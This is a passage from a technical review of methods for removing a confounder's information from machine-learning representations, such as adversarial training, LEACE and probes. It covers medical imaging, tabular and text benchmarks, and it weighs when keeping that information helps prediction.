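With λ = 0.25, the encoder keeps both features, and the label predictor follows B as in ordinary training. With λ = 1, it keeps only A, which gives 80% accuracy in both training and the reversed test. With λ = 2, it keeps nothing, because A also matches Z 74% of the time in training. Keeping only A is best when λ is between about 0.48 and 1.6. An adversary trained only on examples with the same label would remove the upper limit, since A carries no information about Z among them. Accuracy on held-out training data can't be used to choose λ here, because it is highest when the encoder keeps B.

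Ganin and colleagues designed the method for a slightly different problem, in which Z records whether an example comes from the labelled training data or from unlabelled new data. They base it on an earlier theorem about the error on the new data. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, the error is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the error on the training data
- a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two datasets apart
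- a term β, which is at least the lowest total error that any single classifier achieves on the two datasets

Adversarial training reduces the first two, but its objective does not control β. In the running example, B equals 1 half the time in both training and the reversed test, so an adversary could not use B alone to tell the two datasets apart. B also predicts the training labels better than A does. An encoder trained against that adversary could therefore keep B and drop A, and its accuracy in the reversed test would be 14%. With B alone, the error is 14% in training and 86% in the reversed test, so β is at least 1. The theorem still holds, but its bound is useless. For a confounding shift, the adversary has to predict the confounder rather than the dataset.

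The theorem also requires the adversary to be at least as flexible as the label predictor. Otherwise, the label predictor might use traces of Z that the adversary cannot detect.

### The confusion loss

Gradient reversal can fail because an adversary has a high loss when it is confidently wrong, not only when it has no information to use. Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021) encountered this problem when removing scanner information from brain images in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*. With two datasets from different scanners, their adversary ended up 7.2% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Reversing its answers would have given about 93% accuracy, so the scanner information was still there.

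They used a confusion loss instead. If the adversary gives probability p_k to scanner k out of N, the encoder minimises

−(1/N) Σ_k log p_k

This loss is smallest when every scanner gets the probability 1/N, so the encoder is not rewarded for making the adversary reliably wrong. The adversary still trains in the usual way to identify the correct scanner. Because the two losses conflict, each batch has three separate stages. The first improves the main prediction, the second improves the adversary while the encoder stays fixed, and the third changes the encoder while the adversary stays fixed.

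Dinsdale and colleagues first train without the third stage until the main prediction stops improving, to check that the adversary can identify the scanner before removal starts. Otherwise, its later failure would not be evidence that the scanner information had been removed. Removal raised the training time from 0.88 to 1.53 seconds per batch but did not increase prediction time.

### CF-Net

The best-known early demonstration in medical imaging is CF-Net (confounder-free neural network), by Zhao and colleagues. Unlike the basic method, it trains its adversary only on examples with similar labels, so that the encoder can keep differences between the label groups. It also replaces the usual loss with the negative squared correlation between the true and predicted confounder, which works for continuous confounders such as age. Because the correlation is squared, the encoder cannot satisfy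 the objective by making the adversary's predictions systematically wrong.

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues diagnosed HIV from brain scans of 122 patients and 223 controls. The patients were older on average (51 years versus 45), so a network could partly rely on signs of ageing. HIV also speeds up brain ageing, so removing every trace of age could remove signs of the disease. They therefore trained the adversary only on controls, to remove the effects of normal ageing.

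They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on patients and on controls. On the whole cohort, using people held out from training, it was 71.6% for an ordinary network and 74.1% for CF-Net. On a subset where patients and controls had similar ages, the figures were 68.4% and 74.2%. The difference was statistically significant on the matched subset (p = 0.035) but not on the whole cohort (p = 0.068). One would expect removal to reduce accuracy somewhat on the whole cohort, where age still predicts HIV, just as dropping B lowers it by 6 points in the running example when nothing shifts.

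The size of the gain is uncertain because the reported figures are not quite consistent. The whole cohort and the matched subset both contain 122 patients, apparently the same people, and Zhao and colleagues did not retrain the networks between the two tests. Yet the ordinary network detected 59.8% of patients in the whole cohort and 52.5% in the matched subset. Its implied accuracy on controls hardly changed (about 83% and 84%), so the fall in its score from 71.6% to 68.4% comes entirely from the unexplained drop in patients detected.

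Splitting the matched subset by age gives a clearer sign that age influenced the ordinary network. It detected 65.7% of the older patients but only 36.3% of the younger ones, while CF-Net detected 76.4% and 62.7%, respectively. Maps of the brain regions that most affected the predictions show that the ordinary network relied on areas near the ventricles and cerebellum, which change with age, while CF-Net relied more on areas that other studies link to HIV.

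In the second experiment, Zhao and colleagues predicted sex from the brain scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. The confounder was a score for pubertal development, which was higher among the girls. They trained the adversary on everyone, on girls only and on boys only. The matched subset had 200 boys and 200 girls with the same distribution of scores.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | Whole cohort | Matched subset | Early puberty | Late puberty |
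| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No removal | 90.3 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 90.6 |
| Adversary trained on everyone | 83.0 | 83.3 | 74.1 | 87.3 |
| Adversary trained on girls | 85.2 | 84.3 | 78.2 | 89.0 |
| Adversary trained on boys | 88.8 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 93.0 |

Two of the three versions did worse than no removal in every column. The version trained on boys gained 1.2 points on the matched subset but lost 1.5 on the whole cohort, and its only significant improvement was in early puberty. Zhao and colleagues suggest that boys worked better because they covered the full range of pubertal scores, while few girls had low ones. That is plausible, but either group would have been suitable in principle, and choosing girls would have produced a worse model.

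The third experiment estimated children's bone age from 12,611 X-rays of hands, with sex as the confounder because the boys were older on average. The ordinary network was wrong by 13.8 months on average and tended to give girls higher ages than boys. Zhao and colleagues trained the adversary on 10,000 boys and 10,000 girls, resampled so that their ages matched, and the average error fell to 11.2 months. Training the adversary on all the children did not produce a similar improvement.

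In all three experiments, the test data came from the same collections as the training data. Zhao and colleagues built the matched HIV subset by pairing each patient with the control closest in age. Results on this subset are therefore evidence about what happens when the link between age and diagnosis disappears but the scanners and recruitment stay the same, and not about new hospitals.

Removal also requires the groups to overlap in their confounder values. Zhao and colleagues say that if two groups' values are completely different, no method is guaranteed to remove the bias using the data alone. In the Parkinson's data from three sites, for example, removing all information about the site would also remove much of what distinguishes patients from controls.

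### Removing the scanner from brain scans

Dinsdale and colleagues came closer to testing new sites. They predicted age from brain scans in three datasets, each from a different scanner: UK Biobank (5,508 training scans), OASIS (813) and Whitehall (452). After ordinary training on all three, a classifier could identify the scanner from the representation 96% of the time. After removal, its accuracy was 34%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

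They also trained on two datasets and tested on the third. Their method changes the main loss too, giving each scanner equal weight so that the largest dataset does not dominate. They tested this change separately. The table shows the average error in years on the dataset left out of training.

| Dataset left out | Ordinary training | Equal weight per scanner | Equal weight and removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
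| UK Biobank | 5.71 | 4.56 | 3.38 |
| OASIS | 4.45 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Whitehall | 4.71 | 4.56 | 4.60 |

For UK Biobank, about half of the improvement came from the equal weights and half from removal. For the other two datasets, removal changed the error by about 0.1 years or less. The UK Biobank result is surprisingly good, because the network was trained on 1,265 scans, none from UK Biobank, yet its error there matched that of a network trained with removal on all three datasets. This result would be worth replicating before anyone relies on it.

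In these tests, scanner and age were only weakly related. Dinsdale and colleagues also created a strong link by selecting training scans from UK Biobank and OASIS so that the two age ranges overlapped by only 10 years. They then tested on the full ranges. With ordinary training, the average error was 9.7 years on UK Biobank and 13.6 on OASIS. With removal on all the scans, it was 4.2 and 4.3 years, and with removal only on scans from the shared age range, it was 3.9 and 4.0. These gains are large, but the paper gives no result for equal weights alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removal.

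Removal failed when the confounder was closely tied to the label and the adversary trained on everyone's scans. In this test, 80% of the people below the median age were women and 80% of those above it were men. Training became unstable after about five passes through the data, and the error in predicted age on UK Biobank rose from 3.45 years with ordinary training to 5.25. Removing sex using only a subset in which it was balanced across ages gave an error of 3.53 years, and a classifier could identify sex from the representation only 54% of the time. So removal worked here only with a step much like the subsampling in the previous section, although the age predictor could still learn from all the scans.

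### Other penalties on the representation

One can also penalise the dependence between R and Z directly. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between the distributions of R in two groups. It uses a kernel, k, a function that is large when two representations are similar. If r and r′ come from one group and s and s′ from the other, then

MMD² = E[k(r,r′)] + E[k(s,s′)] − 2E[k(r,s)]

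This distance is zero if representations are as similar across groups as within them. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The encoder minimises the label loss plus λ times this distance, with no second network to train. With the simplest kernel (the product of the two values), the distance in the running example is 0.9 for B and 0.48 for A. Among examples with the same label, it is still 0.9 for B but 0 for A. Makar and colleagues combine a penalty of this type with reweighting.

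Other methods split the representation into one part that predicts Y and another that predicts Z, and penalize dependence between the parts. Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, compared two such penalties with an adversary. One was distance correlation, which is zero only for independent variables. The other was mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They estimated it with an extra network.

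The task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. Sex and diagnosis corresponded in 95% of the training images and 5% of the reversed test images. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Method | Same link as in training | Reversed link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.985 | 0.458 |
| Distance correlation | 0.983 | 0.534 |
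| Adversary | 0.955 | 0.674 |
| Mutual information | 0.938 | 0.877 |

The adversary recovered about half as much as the mutual information penalty. Repeating examples from the rarer combinations of sex and diagnosis gave 0.798 on the reversed test, better than the adversary. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) reports a larger benchmark in which the best models combined this rebalancing with a penalty on the representation. The paper also applies MMD to the two parts of the representation, which is questionable because two variables can have the same distribution and still be completely dependent, as two copies of one feature are.

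### Erasing Z from a finished representation

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns each image or text into a vector of features called an embedding. They may be unable to retrain the model, but they can edit the embeddings.

Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, trained a small network to transform embeddings of chest CT scans while an adversary tried to predict age and sex from the result. A linear classifier identified sex with 99.4% accuracy from the original embeddings and 64.7% from the transformed ones. Accuracy at predicting lung cancer within a year stayed at 98.6%. That figure means little, because few people in a screening trial develop cancer within a year and a model that always predicted no cancer would also score well. However, the AUC also rose slightly. The test patients came from the same trial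 as the training patients.

Linear erasure needs no adversary. Belrose and colleagues set out the best-known method in *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure. They prove that no linear classifier can predict Z from R better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average of R is the same for every value of Z. A linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on the group's average features, so groups with equal averages look the same to it on average. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the features as little as possible:

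1. It rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. It removes the directions in which they vary with Z.
3. It undoes the rescaling.

The whole edit is a single formula, and applying it to a new case does not require that case's Z.

In the running example, LEACE leaves only the score A − 0.53B, whose average is 0.23 for both values of Z. A linear classifier trained on this score follows A, but the guarantee covers only linear classifiers. The score has a different value for each of the four combinations of A and B, so a nonlinear classifier can recover B exactly and follow it again.

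Erasure can also remove information about Y when Y and Z are strongly linked. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a variant, SPLICE, that leaves the covariance between the features and the label unchanged. They used it to remove gender when identifying professors from short biographies, and to remove language when detecting toxic comments. When label and confounder were strongly linked in training, SPLICE had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE on test data without the link. However, they prove that refitting the final linear classifier without a penalty on its weights makes the two methods' predictions identical, so SPLICE's advantage depends on using that penalty or not refitting the classifier.

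*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes TC-LEACE, a version of the method that equalises the averages only among examples with the same label. In the running example, this keeps A intact and removes B, so even a nonlinear classifier could not recover B.

He and colleagues tested it on embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The label was a collapsed lung, and the confounder was the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while TC-LEACE lowered it only to 0.865. After either method, the strongest classifiers they tried could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of about 0.77, down from 0.87.

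They aimed to protect patients' privacy and did not test on shifted data. But they also compared untreated collapsed lungs with images showing no collapsed lung, and neither group had a tube that could help the classifier. A classifier that relies on tubes could miss these untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Erasing the tube information made their cases harder to detect. The linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.886 with the original embeddings to 0.854 after TC-LEACE and 0.808 after LEACE.

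## The case for keeping the confounder's information

Removing a confounder's information protects a predictor if the link between confounder and label changes. But it also discards evidence about the label that would be useful if the link stayed the same or changed in a known way.

In the running example, someone who knows that the link has reversed can predict the opposite of Z and be right 90% of the time. If new cases don't include Z, they can predict the opposite of feature B and be right 86% of the time. Someone who doesn't know about the reversal will keep predicting as they did in training.

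| Evidence followed | Training | Reversed test, new link unknown | Reversed test, new link known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Z | 90% | 10% | 90% |

With the right link, using A and B together also improves the predicted probabilities. Their average loss in the reversed test is 0.445 bits, the same as in training, compared with 0.722 bits for A alone.

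B predicts Y more accurately than A only when Y and Z are strongly linked, in either direction. If Y equals Z in a known share q of new cases, q must be above 5/6 or below 1/6. Z itself beats A only when q is above 0.8 or below 0.2.

One can even estimate q without labels or Z, from how often A and B agree. They agree with probability 0.23 + 0.54q, which is 72% in training and 28% in the reversed test, so a hundred unlabelled cases would be enough to detect the reversal. But this works only if A is as reliable as before and B still tracks Z. If A stopped indicating Y at all, A and B would agree half the time, and one would wrongly conclude that Y and Z had become unrelated.

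### Confounders that cause the label

Keeping the information is more attractive when the confounder causes the label, because their association is then less likely to be an accident of data collection. Breast cancer, for example, is roughly 100 times as common in women as in men. Suppose that 1% of women and 0.01% of men have it. If a representation is marginally independent of sex, any detector that uses only this representation flags the same share of men as of women. A detector that flags 1% of women must then flag 1% of men, and at least 99 of every 100 men it flags are healthy.

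*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* also makes the general point that when an attribute and the label are dependent, a predictor cannot be optimal if its representation is fully independent of the attribute.

Conditional independence is less costly. It allows the detector to flag more women than men, since more women have the disease, and the developer can then add sex back as a separate input. If R is independent of Z given Y, Bayes' rule gives

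odds of Y = 1 given r and z = (odds of Y = 1 given z) × P(r|Y=1) / P(r|Y=0)

In the running example, when A and Z are both 1, the odds are 9 × 4 = 36 in training and 1/9 × 4 = 4/9 in the reversed test. Only the first factor changes, so someone who learns the new rates can replace it without retraining.

Keeping the confounder's information also helps when the data exaggerate a real causal link. If a hospital recruited mostly men as healthy controls, sex would predict breast cancer even better in its data than in the population. Replacing the rates in the data with the population's makes more sense than hiding sex from the model.

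### All features or only causes

The best-known evidence for keeping information comes from research on whether a predictor should use only the causes of the label, which is a slightly different question. In theory, a predictor restricted to those causes should transfer well to new data, because the way they produce the label stays the same when other things change. Nastl and Hardt tested this idea in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024).

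They used 16 classification tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came in several domains, such as regions of the US, and they kept some domains for testing. For each task, they consulted the research literature and sorted the features:

- Causal features almost certainly affect the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for. For diabetes, these include education, past smoking and sex.
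- Arguably causal features include all of those, plus features that plausibly affect the label or that affect it and may also be affected by it. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
- Anti-causal features are effects of the label. Diabetes raises the risk of hypertension.

A study that trained about 42,000 models on 16 tasks found that using all the features gave the best accuracy, up to error bars, on both familiar and new domains in every task. In 7 tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from familiar to new domains with all features than with only the causal ones. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy on new domains in all 5 tasks that had anti-causal features. Of 500 random subsets of features tested per task, almost none significantly beat the full set. The exceptions were in a task of predicting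 whether a student would answer a question correctly, where the better subsets left out the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause.

Some of this advantage arises because the causal models had so few features. The causal set for predicting death in hospital, for example, had 5 of the 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the majority label. The arguably causal sets were a fairer comparison, and in 15 tasks the drop in accuracy with those sets was indistinguishable from the drop with all features.

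A bigger problem with applying these results to a measured confounder is that the experiment doesn't compare keeping the confounder with removing it. Nastl and Hardt count sex as a cause of diabetes, and age, gender and race as causes of income. These variables, which developers most often try to remove, are therefore in both the restricted set and the full one.

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the datasets where using all features had the largest advantage. Many of the features classified as causal were among those whose relationship with the label changed most between domains, while many of the non-causal ones hardly changed. They conclude that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or there were unmeasured confounders. In either case, relying on non-causal features with a stable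 relationship to the label did little harm.

They also ran a simulation in which the links don't hold steady. The label is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is a cause, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. When s was still 1 in the test data, a linear regression on all the features won. When s was −1, the regression on x alone won. If x and r are unrelated, the algebra is simple. Leaving out r adds an error proportional to s², and using the training weights for r adds one proportional to (1 − s)². At s = −1 that is four times as much error from using r as from ignoring it, but r is worth using as long as s stays above one half.

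Nastl and Hardt accept that causal features can do better after a strong shift, as they did in their own simulations. They suggest that ordinary training does so well on real tables because, if every domain is a reweighting of every other with only positive weights, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but not in general. For example, the reversed test is a positive reweighting of the training data (1/9 where Y equals Z and 9 elsewhere), yet the best classifier for the training data scores 14% on it.

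### Hidden confounders

Another explanation, from Reddy and colleagues, is that these datasets have hidden confounders. They assume that a hidden variable U affects both X and Y, and that environments, such as states or hospitals, differ in how common each value of U is. In their example, a state's economic policies affect both household income and whether a household receives food stamps.

Methods for shifted data often assume that one conditional distribution is the same in every environment. P(X|Y) is stable if U affects only the label and the label causes the input, and P(Y|X) is stable if U affects only the input and the input causes the label. When U affects both, neither distribution is stable, but P(X,Y|U) still is. For example, P(y|x) averages P(y|x,u) over the values of U with weights P(u|x), which depend on how common each value of U is in the environment.

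In their simulation, Y rises with X within every environment but falls with X in the pooled data, so a linear regression on X alone got the direction wrong, as did several methods designed for shifted data. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, recovered the right direction. Adding a feature that U influences improved the predictions further.

To explain this, Reddy and colleagues split up the mutual information between the label Y and the prediction Ŷ. With E for the environment,

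I(Y;Ŷ) = I(R;Y|E) − ½I(R;E|Y) + ½I(Y;E) + ½I(R;E) − ½I(Y;E|R) − I(R;Y|Ŷ)

The last term is the information R contains about the label that the final prediction does not use. The table gives the other terms for the running example, in bits, with the training data and the reversed test counted as two equally common environments.

| Term | What it measures | R = A and B | R = A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
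| I(R;Y\|E) | information about the label within each environment | 0.555 | 0.278 |
| I(R;E\|Y) | how much R differs between environments for the same label | 0.416 | 0 |
| I(Y;E) | how much the label's frequency differs | 0 | 0 |
| I(R;E) | how much R reveals about the environment | 0.139 | 0 |
| I(Y;E\|R) | how much the meaning of R differs | 0.277 | 0 |
| Total | the most that a prediction from R can contain | 0.278 | 0.278 |

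Adversarial training against the environment reduces I(R;E). This term has a plus sign, so Reddy and colleagues warn that reducing it can make predictions less informative. That can happen, but the terms don't change independently. Here, dropping B lowers both I(R;E) and the terms with minus signs, and the total stays the same.

Their main theorem states that when U affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, the four middle terms cancel. That leaves

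I(Y;Ŷ) = I(R;Y|E) − I(R;Y|Ŷ)

so the way to predict well would be to learn as much as possible about the relationship within each environment. The proof doesn't support this. For the case where Y causes X, it relies on two inequalities, I(R;E) ≥ I(R;E|Y) and I(Y;E|R) ≥ I(Y;E). But I(R;E) − I(R;E|Y) always equals I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|R), so both inequalities can hold only if both are equalities. The other case has the same problem. With A and B in the table, the shortened formula would give 0.555 bits, twice what is available.

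A weaker version of the claim does hold. In this example, the relationships specific to each environment add 0.277 bits, but only for a predictor that receives the environment as an input or can infer it. The simulation used summary statistics for this purpose, and the rate at which A and B agree would also work.

### The experiments on hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues then used eight of the public datasets, with Nastl and Hardt's feature groups. They compared ordinary training of boosted decision trees and a neural network with three methods meant for shifted data. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst environment, IRM looks for a representation for which the same final classifier is best in every environment, and VREx penalises differences in error between environments. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

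| Method | Familiar data, all features | New data, causal features | New data, arguably causal | New data, all features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Nearly all the gain came from moving to the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features raised the boosted trees' accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered the neural network's by 0.5. So these results are good evidence for including arguably causal features, but weak evidence for including features that clearly aren't causes.

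The set-up may also partly explain the poor results for IRM and VREx, since these methods have a penalty weight that needs tuning and the figures are averages over five random choices of settings. In a second comparison on five datasets, the neural network scored 80.9% on new data and Group DRO 79.6%, but IRM was still far behind at 65.5%. None of the methods tested was an adversary trained to hide a recorded confounder.

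It is also unclear whether hidden confounding explains the results. Reddy and colleagues cite estimates of I(Y;E|X), which measures how much the relationship between X and Y differs between environments. For seven of the eight datasets, the estimate is between 1.9 and 2.1. The labels are binary, so I(Y;E|X) can't exceed 1 bit, and these estimates must be wrong. Even correct estimates wouldn't distinguish a hidden confounder from, say, a change in the eligibility rules for food stamps.

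*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tries to explain why boosted trees do so well. It argues that boosting implicitly divides the data into environments and predicts well within each. If so, ordinary training can already learn some environment-specific relationships even if no one records the environment.

### What changes when the confounder is measured

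Reddy and colleagues assume that P(X,Y|U) is the same in every environment and only P(U) changes. It follows that P(Y|X,U) is also the same in every environment. If the confounder U were measured, and known for each new case, an ordinary model with U as an extra input would therefore work in any environment, provided the training data covered the same values of U.

Confounding shift changes P(Y|Z) itself, which is a worse problem for anyone who wants to keep Z. In the running example, a model that receives Z fails in the reversed test even though P(Z) doesn't change.

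Letting U record whether Y equals Z makes the reversed test fit the hidden-confounder framework. Then P(X,Y|U) is the same in both datasets, and the share of cases with U = 1 falls from 90% to 10%. But Z alone doesn't reveal U for a new case, because determining U also requires the label. The arguments about hidden confounders therefore don't justify keeping a measured Z when its link to the label may change. They do suggest that an investigator who removes or adjusts for Z should still worry about unrecorded confounders.

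The same distinction matters for features that stand in for a confounder. Reddy and colleagues argue that adding them makes the relationship between input and label more stable. This is plausible when only the mix of confounder values changes. In the running example, adding B makes the relationship less stable, because P(Y|A) is the same in training and the reversed test but P(Y|A,B) is not.

### Inferring the confounder for new data

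Some methods try to work out the confounder from other evidence. Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, use a proxy, a recorded variable that reflects the hidden one. Suppose one wants to predict children's cognitive ability from whether the family takes part in a social programme. Socioeconomic status affects both and is hard to record, but the father's occupation and the family's income reflect it. The method needs the proxy only in training:

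1. Fit a model in which the input predicts U and U predicts the proxy S, so that P(s|x) = Σ_u P(s|u) P(u|x).
2. Train one predictor for each value of U, and combine their outputs in proportion to P(u|x).
3. For new data, use the unlabelled inputs to estimate how common each value of U has become. Multiply each P(u|x) by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

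Prashant and colleagues report better results than existing methods on synthetic and real data. They prove that the first step approximately recovers U under certain assumptions. The proxy and the input must be independent given U, and the proxy must distinguish the values of U, so it needs at least as many values as U has. For each value of U, some inputs must also make that value more likely than not. If the clearest inputs for each value give it a probability of at least η, the error is at most of order (1 − η)/(2η − 1), which shrinks to zero as η approaches 1. They argue that η will be close to 1 for inputs with many informative features, such as images.

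With a measured confounder, one could use the recorded values instead of carrying out the first step. But the third step corrects only for a change in how common each value is. The frequencies of Z don't change in the running example, so the correction has no effect, and the combined predictor is the same as the ordinarily trained one, which scores 14% in the reversed test.

Hidden confounding does not require learning separate relationships. In *Boosted Control Functions*, Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023) define a stronger kind of invariance that can hold even with hidden confounding, and build a predictor from it. They report that, on synthetic and real datasets, the predictor generalises well compared with ordinary training.

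### When nobody knows which links will last

Defenders of removal and adjustment usually reply that a developer rarely knows in advance how the link will change. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, give the example of a sentiment classifier trained on data in which Amazon reviews are mostly positive, but after deployment they become mostly negative. They write U for the hidden confounder and assume that P(y|x,u) is stable while P(u|x) changes in an unknown way.

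They point out that preparing for the worst P(u|x) within some range is difficult because nobody can say what range is reasonable for a variable that was never measured, and that the result may be too cautious if little changes. They instead propose replacing P(u|x) with P(u) by default. This is the backdoor formula again, chosen here because the new environment is unknown. Because U is hidden, they need further assumptions to estimate it. They report that a version built on BERT did better than standard methods when they planted misleading correlations in text.

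How uncertain someone must be about the link to justify giving up the information depends on the stakes. Suppose the link in the running example will either stay the same or reverse completely. Following B then gives higher expected accuracy than following A only if the chance of a reversal is below 1 in 12. If Z itself is available, following it beats following A when that chance is below 1 in 8. Someone who cares about the worst case should prefer A even if a reversal is very unlikely.

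Accuracy on familiar data can't determine whether to keep the confounder's information. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) show in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that on benchmarks where a misleading correlation reverses, models that do better on familiar data don't reliably do better on new data.

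## What it shows when an adversary cannot recover the confounder

The argument for removal assumes that the finished representation R contains no information about the confounder Z. Developers usually infer this when an adversary trained to predict Z from R does no better than guessing. The inference is valid for a perfect adversary, but real adversaries often miss information that another classifier can recover.

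### The ideal case

The adversary gives each value of Z a probability, q(z|r). Its loss L_Z is the cross-entropy, the average of −log q(z|r) over the true values of Z, which splits into two parts:

L_Z = H(Z|R) + E[KL(p(z|R) ‖ q(z|R))]

The conditional entropy H(Z|R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains after R and the true probabilities p(z|r) are known. The KL divergence measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative and is zero only when they match. The adversary's expected loss is the sum of these two terms, so its lowest possible value is H(Z|R). In *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017), Xie, Dai and colleagues prove that an adversary with unlimited capacity and training time reaches this minimum.

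The mutual information between R and Z is I(R;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|R), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing R. With a perfect adversary, the encoder's objective becomes

E = L_Y − λH(Z|R) = L_Y + λI(R;Z) − λH(Z)

The encoder cannot change H(Z), so it minimises the label loss plus λ times the information that R contains about Z. That information is zero only if R and Z are independent. If the adversary trains separately within each label group, the same derivation gives I(R;Z|Y), which is zero only if R and Z are independent given Y.

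In the running example, H(Z) is 1 bit. A perfect adversary's loss is 0.827 bits when R contains only feature A and 0.252 when it contains both A and B. So A has 0.173 bits of information about Z, and the two features together have 0.748.

### Why a weaker adversary proves less

A real adversary has a positive KL term, so

H(Z) − L_Z = I(R;Z) − E[KL(p ‖ q)] ≤ I(R;Z)

The adversary's loss gives only a lower bound on the information that the representation R contains about the confounder Z. If an adversary predicts Z better than chance on fresh data, R contains information about Z, but R could still contain any amount up to H(Z), the entropy of Z, when the adversary fails. The encoder can lower the bound by removing the information or by storing it in a form that this adversary can't decode, and the objective rewards both equally.

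The LEACE score from the running example, A − 0.53B, shows how large the gap can be. The best linear adversary has a loss of 1 bit, so the lower bound on the information about Z is zero. But the score still contains all 0.748 bits of that information, and a nonlinear classifier can use it to predict Z with 95% accuracy.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, account for this limitation by defining usable information relative to a family V of predictors, such as linear classifiers or networks of a certain size. It is the reduction in the family's lowest achievable loss when it receives R. Enlarging the family can lower its best loss given R but never raise it. Using three datasets common in fairness research, they trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tried to recover it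 with others. The family used in training mostly failed to recover the attribute, but the others recovered more.

An upper bound would be more useful, since pushing it to zero would prove independence. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derive one by training a decoder to reconstruct the input X from R and Z together:

I(R;Z) ≤ I(R;X) − H(X|Z) + reconstruction loss

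The decoder receives Z separately, so R doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty on I(R;X) discourages the encoder from including Z. This method needs no adversary, but the bound depends on H(X|Z), which nobody knows for real images or text, so a developer can lower the bound without knowing how far above zero it still is.

*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) also starts from an upper bound, but uses an adversary to estimate that bound from below. The estimate can therefore fall above or below the quantity being bounded, and the paper notes that it reaches the true upper bound only as the adversary approaches its global optimum.

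### What fresh probes find

The usual check is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict Z from R. The probe can train on fixed representations until it converges, whereas the adversary had to train against an encoder that changed at every step.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, against an adversary trained to predict the author's race, gender or age. They balanced the data so that these attributes were unrelated to the labels and guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the test with sentiment and race, the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, but a probe with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used to train the encoder, the probe reached 59.7%.

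| Label | Attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversary | Probe accuracy, after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the detectable signal in the first case and very little in the third. Because the data were balanced, the probe could not have succeeded by predicting the label from R and then the attribute from the label.

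Elazar and Goldberg then tried adversaries with more hidden units, larger values of λ, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy for race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the sentiment task at all. When they linked race to sentiment in the training data, which is closer to real confounding, the probe's accuracy was 60.6% with the standard adversary of 300 hidden units and 69.4% with one of 5,000, so a larger adversary does not always work better in practice.

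A weak probe can also fail to detect a confounder that remains in the representation. Xie and colleagues tested their adversarially trained representations with logistic regression, which did about as well as always guessing the majority group. Moyer and colleagues reimplemented the method for the Adult dataset, a set of US census records, with gender as the attribute to remove. The adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted gender poorly, but a new three-layer network predicted it with 88.8% accuracy, against 67.5% for guessing the majority. They could not reproduce the original results and suggest that they may have accidentally built a stronger adversary. With their own method, the probe's accuracy was 77.6%, which is better, but the representation was still far from independent of gender.

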